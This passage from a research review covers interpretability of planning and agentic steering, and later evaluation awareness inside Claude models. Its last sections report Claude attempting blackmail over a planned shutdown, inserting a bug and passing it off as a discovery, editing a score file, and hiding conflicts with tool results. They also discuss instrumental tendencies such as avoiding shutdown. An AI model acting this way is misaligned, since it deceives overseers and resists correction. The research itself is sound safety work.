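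### Knowing the better move without choosing it

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) decoded the value of each possible move rather than which move came next. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models in 5 × 5 mazes where the agent sees only adjacent cells and keeps a record of the cells it has seen. They defined a move's value by the distance that would remain to the goal, treating unseen cells as open. The models often went back and forth between the same two cells.

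A linear probe identified the best move in at least about 98% of states. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the model was wrong in about 40% to 44% of states.

This shows that the activations contain enough information to choose well, but it is less certain that the model has computed the values. If an activation records the direction of the goal and which neighbouring cells are blocked, a trained probe might be able to rank the moves quite accurately even if the model never compared them.

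Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. A probe finds a direction that separates good moves from bad ones, which need not be the direction in which activations normally change when the values change. Luo and colleagues therefore estimated the second direction from pairs of mazes that were identical except that one cell was open or blocked. They fitted a matrix B so that

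Δh ≈ B Δv

where Δv is the change in the values of the four moves and Δh is the change in the activation. To make a move more attractive, they added B times the desired change in value. This influenced the models' choices more consistently, especially in later layers. In WebShop they built the edit from differences between products, and used the probe to decide how to steer. The larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

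This is better causal evidence than the single-layer patching provided, but blocking a cell in the maze both changes the value of the moves and adds a wall, and B may carry information about both.

### Learning what "attack" means

Planning also requires knowing what each action does. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the solver must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary problems but only about a third of the disguised ones.

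They disguised the problems with more vocabularies and found that misleading words lowered the model's accuracy the most. The model solved 5% of problems with a gardening vocabulary of "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", and almost half with some less coherent vocabularies.

To track the meaning of each action, the researchers averaged the activations at the tokens that name it and subtracted the average over all four actions. Early in the reasoning, the representation of "attack", which means "pick up" in one disguised version of the puzzle, had little in common with those of the words for "pick up" in other versions. After about 7,000 tokens, the representations of equivalent actions had become similar, and those of different actions had moved apart. The representations also resembled those from ordinary Blocksworld. The base model showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's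 reasoning, so the ability does not depend on reasoning training. Reasoning models probably benefit because they write enough text for the new meanings to develop.

To test whether these representations help, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the early reasoning on new problems, wherever the matching words appeared:

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v, rescaled to the length of h

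On the original disguise, one of the most responsive, the success rate rose from 33% to 43% at the best layer, measured on about 100 problems. Averaged over 14 disguises, the gain was statistically significant in three of eight settings, where it was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight settings.

The control results are also mixed. Random vectors did not help at layer 20, but they did in the earliest layers, perhaps by weakening the words' everyday meanings. In a smaller test, vectors assigned to the wrong actions also helped from about layer 30 onwards. But subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Together, these results suggest the new representations help a little. They represent the meaning of an action, which a planner needs, but not a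 chosen sequence of actions or a way of choosing one.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts about a planning problem. In *A Close Look at World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans. Linear probes could then distinguish legal actions from illegal ones and recover some, but not all, of the facts that define a state. The probes worked even in some models whose output probabilities poorly separated legal from illegal actions.

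### How far ahead, and how many routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations on a prompt reveal about its later decisions. They trained small models the size of GPT-3 Small on an artificial grammar or on path-finding. An auxiliary network compressed the activations drastically, in one case from about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. They then counted how often each prompt code A occurred with each code B for a later token, and calculated the mutual information:

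I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is zero when the codes are unrelated and rises as one becomes more informative about the other.

For the grammar, the information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth later token. The pattern was different for path-finding, where the model read a shuffled list of links between numbered points and wrote a route from point 1 to point 2, such as "1 11 8 2". The prompt activations stayed informative about later points, and on short routes they contained more information about the second middle point than the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal. It might also happen because the second middle point appears next to the goal in the prompt, so the model can find it in one step.

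Each problem had two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. When the model wrote one correct route, its activations on the prompt still carried information about the other. For short routes, they carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about a decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 on the longer routes and also solved more of those problems (85% compared with 60%).

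Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness, but the result does not show that the model compares the routes. By design, the goal has only two links, one to each correct route. A model that encoded only the goal's neighbours would therefore hold information about the unused route and none about the decoy. The study included no interventions that could distinguish between these explanations.

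For ordinary web text, the researchers found information about upcoming tokens mostly in the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens. This does not show how far ahead a model plans when it writes prose.

### Future moves in a Sokoban network

Researchers can explain a much smaller network more completely. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search program. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board, so a researcher can view a channel as a picture.

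Many channels store future moves. When a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network's plan includes pushing a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

Clearing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the box channels made the network take a different action, which the experimenters had chosen, in 86% of trials.

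The researchers also traced how the network builds a path:

1. It activates squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Connections between channels extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. At a wall, the activation becomes negative. The same connections carry the negative value back along the path and erase the dead end, so another route can develop.
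4. Where two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

They tested these steps by intervening on the network. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the plan went through the wall. When they removed the suppressing connections, both competing routes stayed active. Strengthening the connections that update the memory by 20% let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had failed above 15 × 15. The backtracking vectors for written reasoning, by contrast, can trigger a change of approach, but they don't show how the model detects that an approach has failed.

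Studying how the network forms its plan also revealed a preference that its routes alone would not show. The network appears to favour the route that connects first. This is normally the shortest route, which training encouraged by penalising every step. But when the researchers partly filled in two routes, leaving two squares to fill in each, the network chose the one with 13 steps over the one with 7.

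### What is missing for language models

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search algorithm needs. The language-model studies have found parts of some of them:

| What a search needs | Sokoban network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of the state | Channels for boxes, targets and the player | A rough maze map (Arghal and colleagues) and some facts about block problems (Emami and colleagues), from probes |
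| What each action leads to | Connections that shift activation by one square and stop at walls | Whether an action is legal, from probes, and the meanings of renamed actions, with small steering effects (Kharlapenko and colleagues) |
| Which possibility to explore next | Extension from both ends, straight before turning | No mechanism found in these studies |
| Which plan to follow | The more active route suppresses the other | Values of single moves, which steering can partly influence (Luo and colleagues), but no mechanism for comparing routes |

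The researchers could not interpret 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, and they do not know what makes the network switch between boxes. But they did describe the connections that turn one state of the plan into the next, which nobody has done for the language models discussed here.

Part of the difference comes from the architecture. The Sokoban network keeps the layout of the board in its memory and applies the same small set of connections at every square. A language model reads a maze as a sequence of tokens and has no such layout to inspect, so researchers rely more on probes. In the Sokoban network, edits based on earlier probes for the player's own moves changed the action in 21% of trials, compared with 53% for edits to the matching channels.

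A comparable test for a language model would block a cell halfway along the model's intended route. If the model plans as the Sokoban network does, its representation of that route should weaken and its representation of an alternative should strengthen before it writes anything. Removing the connection that causes this change should then leave the representation of the blocked route in place.

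## Steering an agent's autonomy, tool use and deference

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, and returns the results. At each step the model can act, ask the user or answer. Its tendency to choose each of these is its agentic disposition, which is easier to measure than a plan because every tool call leaves a record. Yap tried to steer this disposition in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

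### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Yap generated 1,520 pairs of prompts for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. In each pair, one prompt was meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. Sparse autoencoders at nine layers converted the model's activations at each prompt's last token into features. For each trait, Yap picked the autoencoder whose features best separated the two kinds of prompt and trained a linear probe on those features.

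The probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Multiplying each feature's direction dⱼ by its weight and adding up the results gives the steering vector:

v = Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ

Yap steered with v instead of amplifying features directly because the autoencoders in the later layers keep only the 64 strongest of 16,384 features at each token and set the rest to zero. Amplifying a feature too weak to reach the top 64 would change nothing, whereas v works at any strength.

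The test had 50 scenarios with five tools, for running code, searching the web, reading files, writing files and asking the user. The tools returned stored responses, and a run lasted at most five turns. Each scenario was run once in each of 36 conditions, one unsteered and 35 steered, for a total of 1,800 runs.

### Fewer questions, more actions

Without steering, the model made 67 tool calls across the 50 scenarios, and 52 of those calls (78%) were questions to the user. It called no tool in 38% of scenarios.

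At strength 2, the autonomy vector cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls has a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.43. Nearly half of the steered model's calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did.

The useful range of steering strengths was narrow. At strength 1, questions rose slightly, to 1.46, though this could be chance. Strength 3 worked about as well as strength 2. At strength 5, the model called no tool in any scenario, which Yap treats as a total collapse of its output. Yap tested no strengths between 3 and 5, so the collapse could begin anywhere in that range.

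These counts do not show whether the extra actions were useful or whether the model should have asked. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, measured how asking fewer questions can harm a model's performance. They had models label every step with a heading such as "Code", "Search" or "AskUser", and made a steering vector for each heading. One set of tasks left out details that only the user could supply. Steering Llama-3.1-8B away from asking cut its tool calls on these tasks from 3.77 to 1.32, and its score for summarising what the user wanted fell from 70.2 to 55.2.

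### Five labels, mostly one behaviour

Yap then checked how each vector affected the measures for the other traits. The table gives Cohen's d between the model steered at strength 2 and the unsteered model. R² is the share of the variation in held-out labels that the probe explained.

| Vector | Probe R² | Runs without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
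| Autonomy | 0.865 | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.792 | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.08 |
| Deference | 0.737 | +0.52 | +0.75 | +0.19 |
| Persistence | 0.561 | +1.29 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk-taking | 0.795 | +1.29 | +0.26 | −0.49 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to ask. Yap concludes that they mainly move the model along a single "agency axis" from deferring to acting, while the traits show up in details such as which tools the model prefers. With the autonomy vector, the model used a mix of code and web searches, whereas 88% of its calls with the tool-use vector at strength 3 were web searches.

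Although the vectors share an effect on behaviour, they point in different directions. No two have a cosine similarity above 0.086, but most come from different layers, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives an example of unrelated directions leading to the same choice. A model steered along an organisation axis left some recipes scattered because collecting them would add more structure than the cooking needed. When steered along a sensation-seeking axis, it also left them scattered, but because searching for them was exciting. A measure that records only the choice would not distinguish these two tendencies.

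Yap's measures probably exaggerate the convergence. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question to the user, even if the model called no tools, so a vector that stops the model from calling tools gets a high autonomy score. This seems to have happened with the persistence and risk vectors, which have the highest autonomy scores but added few calls other than questions. Since most of the model's normal tool calls were questions, almost any disruption of tool calling would reduce the number of questions. Yap does not report results for random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the effect is disruption. The evidence for a shared tendency to act instead of asking therefore comes mainly from the other three vectors.

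Two of the labels are also misleading. The persistence vector made runs shorter, and adding the deference vector made the model ask the user fewer questions, which the test counted as less deference. One possible reason for the deference result is that Yap's prompts defined deference as following instructions literally and not challenging them. A model that does this may carry out the task without asking questions.

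A vector made from prompts about planning could go wrong in the same way. It might make an agent call more tools or ask fewer questions without changing how the agent chooses a sequence of actions. A vector labeled "planning" should predictably change which steps the agent takes, or their order, while the number of tool calls and questions stays roughly constant. For "persistence", checking whether the agent tries again after a failed call would be a better test than counting turns.

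The effect of a vector also depends on what the model does by default. Yap's model usually asked instead of acting, so steering could make it act much more often. In the two models examined in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), agentic traits were already the default.

### Equal probes, unequal steering

Yap's sharpest comparison is between risk-taking and tool use. Both probes used the same autoencoder at layer 21 and predicted their labels almost equally well, with R² of 0.795 and 0.792. The two vectors were similar in length and nearly perpendicular. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised tool calls from 1.34 to 4.26 per scenario. With the risk vector, the agent asked fewer questions but did not take other actions instead. In the condition Yap lists as best for the risk vector, 70% of scenarios had no tool calls.

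Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert". The probe may have picked up a difference in wording or topic between bold and cautious prompts that the model does not use to choose an action.

The contrast is less clear than it first appears. The risk vector's effect on other tool calls is 0.00 in Yap's main results, but 0.26 at strength 2 in the comparison across traits, where the tool-use vector's effect is 0.62. With 50 scenarios per condition, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.4. The risk vector also stopped the model from asking many of its questions, so "inert" is too strong a description.

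The scenarios may also have been a poor test of risk-taking, which Yap measured by the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used a lottery game instead, and both autoencoder features and probe vectors changed how much risk agents took. With moderate steering, agents began to switch to the risky option at a reward of about 75 tokens, the game's currency, while agents whose prompt described them as risk-taking switched at 20. Yap's result covers only one probe direction in one set of scenarios, so risk-taking may well be steerable in other ways.

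Chen and colleagues made a tighter comparison in their heading experiments by testing two vectors for the same behaviour. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe separated steps labelled "Code" from steps labelled "Reasoning" almost perfectly. The probe's direction predicted the behaviour better than the simple difference between averages, but was much less effective at changing it. Steering against code left 1.235 tool calls per maths problem with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference between averages.

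### Why steering during generation did nothing

A model first reads the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then writes its reply one token at a time. When Yap applied the autonomy vector only during writing, at strength 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.74 per scenario and other calls rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Neither change was statistically significant. Applying it only during prefill cut questions to 0.24 and raised other calls to 1.16.

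Yap infers that the choice between asking and acting is made while the model processes the prompt, and that the model then carries this decision forward in its recurrent memory. Three in every four layers of this model are recurrent, which means they update a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens individually. But the remaining layers use ordinary attention and could carry the same information. Yap did not intervene on the recurrent memory, so the experiment does not show which type of layer carries the decision.

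A simpler explanation may be that the edit starts too late. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied seven models, including two smaller ones from the same hybrid Qwen3.5 series. When these models call a tool immediately, their reply starts with a special marker token, which the model predicts from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept those where the model called a tool for one and replied in text to the other. Patching the last-token activation from the request that led to a tool call into the other request produced a tool call in 93.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. An edit that begins only once the model is writing would come one token too late to affect this choice.

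This would explain Yap's result only if the agent usually opened its turns with a tool call. Yap's scenarios use the ReAct format, in which models typically write some reasoning before they act. The choice would then come during generation, where steering should have been able to affect it. Chen and colleagues successfully steered models at that stage by intervening just as the model began to write a heading. In Mistral-Small, this cut tool calls on maths problems from 1.55 to 0.13. Their models were not hybrids, so Yap's explanation could still be right for hybrid models. But Yap's experiment does not show that agents in general choose their actions before they start writing.

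### Simpler vectors for calling a tool

Yap did not compare the autoencoder method with simply subtracting averages, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder helped. Other experiments show that the simpler method can control tool use very well. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), Chen, Siu and colleagues, who also ran the heading experiments, ranked questions by how likely a model was to open its reply with a tool call. They then subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. Subtracting twice the resulting vector stopped all tool calls in the five models they tested. Adding twice the vector raised the call rate from 7% to 82% in Qwen3-4B and to 100% in the other four.

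In Qwen3-4B, the extra calls mostly went to suitable tools. The model searched the web for factual questions, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems went to the calculator. Accuracy on obscure factual questions rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The vector also worked on six tools absent from the examples used to make it, including one for sending email. At high strengths, two of the other models tried to call tools that did not exist.

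To check whether the direction itself determines the decision, the researchers set each activation's component along that direction to a chosen value. Raising that value increased the call rate from 1% to 100% in Gemma-4-E4B, but only from 1% to 16% in Qwen3-4B. The decision in Qwen3-4B must therefore also depend on other parts of the activation.

Gong and colleagues also made their vector by averaging. In Qwen3-8B, adding it produced a tool call for every held-out request of the "discuss" type, and subtracting it stopped every call for the "write" type. They used the same vector in long customer-service conversations, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%.

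Despite its name, the "tool-call vector" seems to capture mainly the absence of a signal that no tool is needed. A prompt that describes tools and the format for calling them already makes a call likely, with an average probability of 0.85 for neutral requests. Words such as "discuss" activate features that lower this probability to about 0.004. Setting five of these features, out of 655,360 in total, to zero made the model call a tool for 25.5% of such requests.

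A model may not call a tool even when its need for one can be read from its activations. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models predicted, before the model replied, whether a question required a tool. Their AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, and they detected the need even in cases where the model failed to use a tool.

It is unclear whether simple averaging would have matched Yap's autonomy vector, because asking the user was itself a tool call in Yap's scenarios. A vector that increases all tool calls could make an agent ask more. There is some evidence that models represent asking separately from other tool calls. In all five models in the heading experiments, the vectors for code and search were more similar to each other than either was to the vector for asking the user.

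### Choosing between tools

Steering can also change which tool a model calls. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over two or three requests for each tool. To switch the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and added the result at the last token of the prompt. With 15 invented tools, in each of eight models, steering produced the target tool's name in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible switches. Without steering, the rate was at most 1%.

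Most of these edits were at the last layer, where steering may only raise the score of the tool's name. An edit at that layer affects only the first token of the name, so it could not switch any of the eight models from "get_weather" to "get_news", which begin the same way. To test for any other effect, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that directly promotes the names. Almost no switches survived at the last layer, but 92% to 100% survived in the middle layers of three models. The middle-layer vector therefore influences the choice of tool before the model turns that choice into a word.

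Reading the model's choice of tool from its activations was less informative, because a separate program that saw only the text of the request predicted the right tool about as well. A successful prediction may therefore reflect the request's topic rather than a decision about which tool to call. Steering was less reliable with real tools. With newly worded requests, it led the model to choose the target tool in 31% to 53% of trials, and Wu and colleagues did not test it inside a running agent.

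### Changing instrumental tendencies by prompt

Some behaviours are useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or gaining access to more systems. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how much models' tendency towards these instrumental behaviours changed when a short addition to the prompt encouraged or discouraged them. Six versions of Qwen3 each gave one written answer to each of 76 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed such behaviour.

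In the instruction-tuned 30-billion-parameter model, the rate was 81.69% with the encouraging addition and 2.82% with the discouraging one. These percentages correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, not 76. The rate in the base model of the same size changed less, from 60.00% to 25.35%. Part of the reduction in the tuned model came from refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72%. Hoscilowicz also reports that larger models showed less of this behaviour under the discouraging prompt, but the two instruction-tuned models differed by only one answer.

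There was no neutral prompt for comparison, so the results do not show how far each addition moved the models from their usual behaviour. The results also concern what a model writes about a scenario, whereas Yap recorded tool calls. A model that endorses avoiding shutdown when the prompt encourages it may not try to avoid shutdown when acting as an agent.

Even so, Hoscilowicz produced a gap of almost 79 percentage points without intervening on the activations or knowing where the model represents anything, so a large change in behaviour is weak evidence that a steering vector has located the tendency it is named after. Yap did not compare the vector with an instruction telling the agent not to ask questions, which would have shown whether the vector achieved anything that an instruction could not.

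An overseer can see an instruction in the prompt, but an activation edit leaves no trace there. The edit can also have effects that its name does not suggest. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for conciseness made a Qwen model more vulnerable to attacks on its safety training.

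## Evaluation awareness and strategic concepts inside Claude

Counting an agent's tool calls in a test shows how it tends to behave only if it would act the same way outside the test. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers can take this into account if the model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, but if it represents this without writing it, they have to look for it in the activations.

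### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a substantially better safety profile than earlier Claude models had. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

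Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active on emails designed to lead the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The researchers then used steering to suppress such features. They also steered with vectors made from contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real, as Hua describes. The steered model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

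The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness is not the main reason for the better safety results. The model also improved on tests that give it too little context to tell them apart from ordinary use. Awareness may still reduce misbehavior in elaborate scenarios such as the blackmail test, even if it explains little of the improvement elsewhere.

### The Jacobian lens

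To steer against evaluation awareness, researchers need to know which features or vectors to use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a less compute-intensive way to find out what an activation represents. Its Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

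The lens starts from sensitivities. Take the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, and change one of its numbers very slightly. The final-layer activations at that token and at later ones change slightly in response. A table of all these responses, with a row for each final number and a column for each original one, is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers computed such matrices on 1,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged them:

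J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average and then by the token-scoring matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. In a sentence about how many legs a spider has, a representation of spiders makes "8" more likely. Across many unrelated texts, the same representation should mostly make "spider" more likely, so the lens shows that word. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, which works in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones.

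The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, which is that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Without a limit on the number of directions, these sums could produce almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions.

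By this measure, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. Its content is recognisable only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lens output is mostly noise, and in later layers it is mainly the next token.

### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. They put the directions for the two words into a matrix V, calculated how much of each the activation contained, and swapped the amounts:

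c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, recovers the two amounts c, and σ swaps them. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant", and the rest of it stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The success rates in the larger tests depended heavily on the kind of concept:

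| Concept swapped | Model | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 70% each |
| Country named in a question about its capital, language and so on | Sonnet 4.5 | 42 of 48 |
| Countries, months, animals and number words together | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 |
| Number words alone | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 48 |

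Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's layers. This suggests that the direction for "ant" doesn't work simply because it contains a little of "6". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also made vectors for the unspoken step by averaging instead of using the lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, although it made up only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space content fixed. This is much better evidence that the model uses these representations than a successful probe would be, but the test covered only short factual questions.

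In one example, Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night," with a line ending in "coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the ending to "morning light". Because "fight" and "light" rhyme, a new rhyme sound cannot explain the change, as with "night" and "light" in the Gemma models. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", as backward planning requires.

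However, the paper gives no success rate for rhymes. Because the edit acted at every token, the result also does not show where the plan was. The edit may have made the familiar phrase "morning light" more likely only just before the model wrote it, much as Hanna and Ameisen suspected happened with "in the night".

While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Replacing 21 with another number changed the answer only at around layer 71 (on a scale from 0 to 100), and replacing 42 did so at around layer 79. The model therefore computes and uses intermediate results in order. However, this task doesn't require it to choose among alternative sequences of steps, as planning would.

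### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed most of the J-space at once. They removed the ten most active directions at each token over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. On two-step questions, the most extensive suppression reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The model also did much worse at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets, falling well below the smaller Haiku 4.5.

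On mathematics problems, suppressing this internal content did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Presumably the model can read intermediate results back from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space.

Some information affects behaviour without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of a question about it. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting what the model does next. A habit such as continuing in the same language can operate regardless of what the lens shows, and a well-practised form of misbehaviour might too.

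### Words missing from the output

In one safety test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed words about coercion while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. Researchers found similar mismatches between the lens and the output in other tests:

| Situation | What the model did | Words in the lens |
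|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads about the affair and the shutdown | Had not yet written anything | leverage, threat, survival, fake, fictional |
| Opus 4.5 receives fabricated search results | Ignored them and reported invented findings | fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug in a program | Inserted one and presented it as a discovery | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 has to improve a system's score | Edited the file containing the score | manipulation, realistic |
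| Opus 4.6 receives a wrong result from a tool | Gave the right answer without mentioning the conflict | hiding, secret |

The words show that the model represents something about deception or coercion, but they don't always show who is doing it. "Leverage" fairly describes the emails whether or not the model is considering using them. In the last case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private. The lens also lists separate words, so it cannot distinguish "I could threaten him" from "someone is threatening me". Claude's vocabulary splits "blackmail" into pieces, so the lens has no single entry for it and showed only "black".

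Models with known faults allow a fairer test, so the researchers compared an ordinary model with versions of a model that Anthropic had deliberately taught to cheat on programming tasks. They read the lens at the start of answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the cheating model and almost absent from the ordinary one. But these words were already common after the model had been trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than an intention to deceive in the task at hand.

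### Removing "fake" from the blackmail test

The words "fake" and "fictional" suggested that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the blackmail scenario as artificial. Gurnee and colleagues selected 28 such tokens from the lens output, including "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing", and removed their directions at every token position throughout the J-space's middle layers. They then ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario.

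Without the edit, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. With the edit, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In those 13 runs, it took the shutdown to be real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most of the others, it still declined, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation.

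A related experiment used a single sparse autoencoder feature. The lens linked it to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", although the texts that activate it most are technical prose. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

### Descriptions in the Opus 4.6 audit

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, the tool that produced the "mouse" edit in the couplet experiments, to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions kept referring to the user as a native speaker of that language, often before any real clue had appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

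In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph like the one used to trace "rabbit" confirmed that the model had calculated the answer beforehand and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

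In one run, Opus 4.6 also declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such unspoken awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if the description of the activations at any of those tokens referred to a test.

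The method detected evaluation awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

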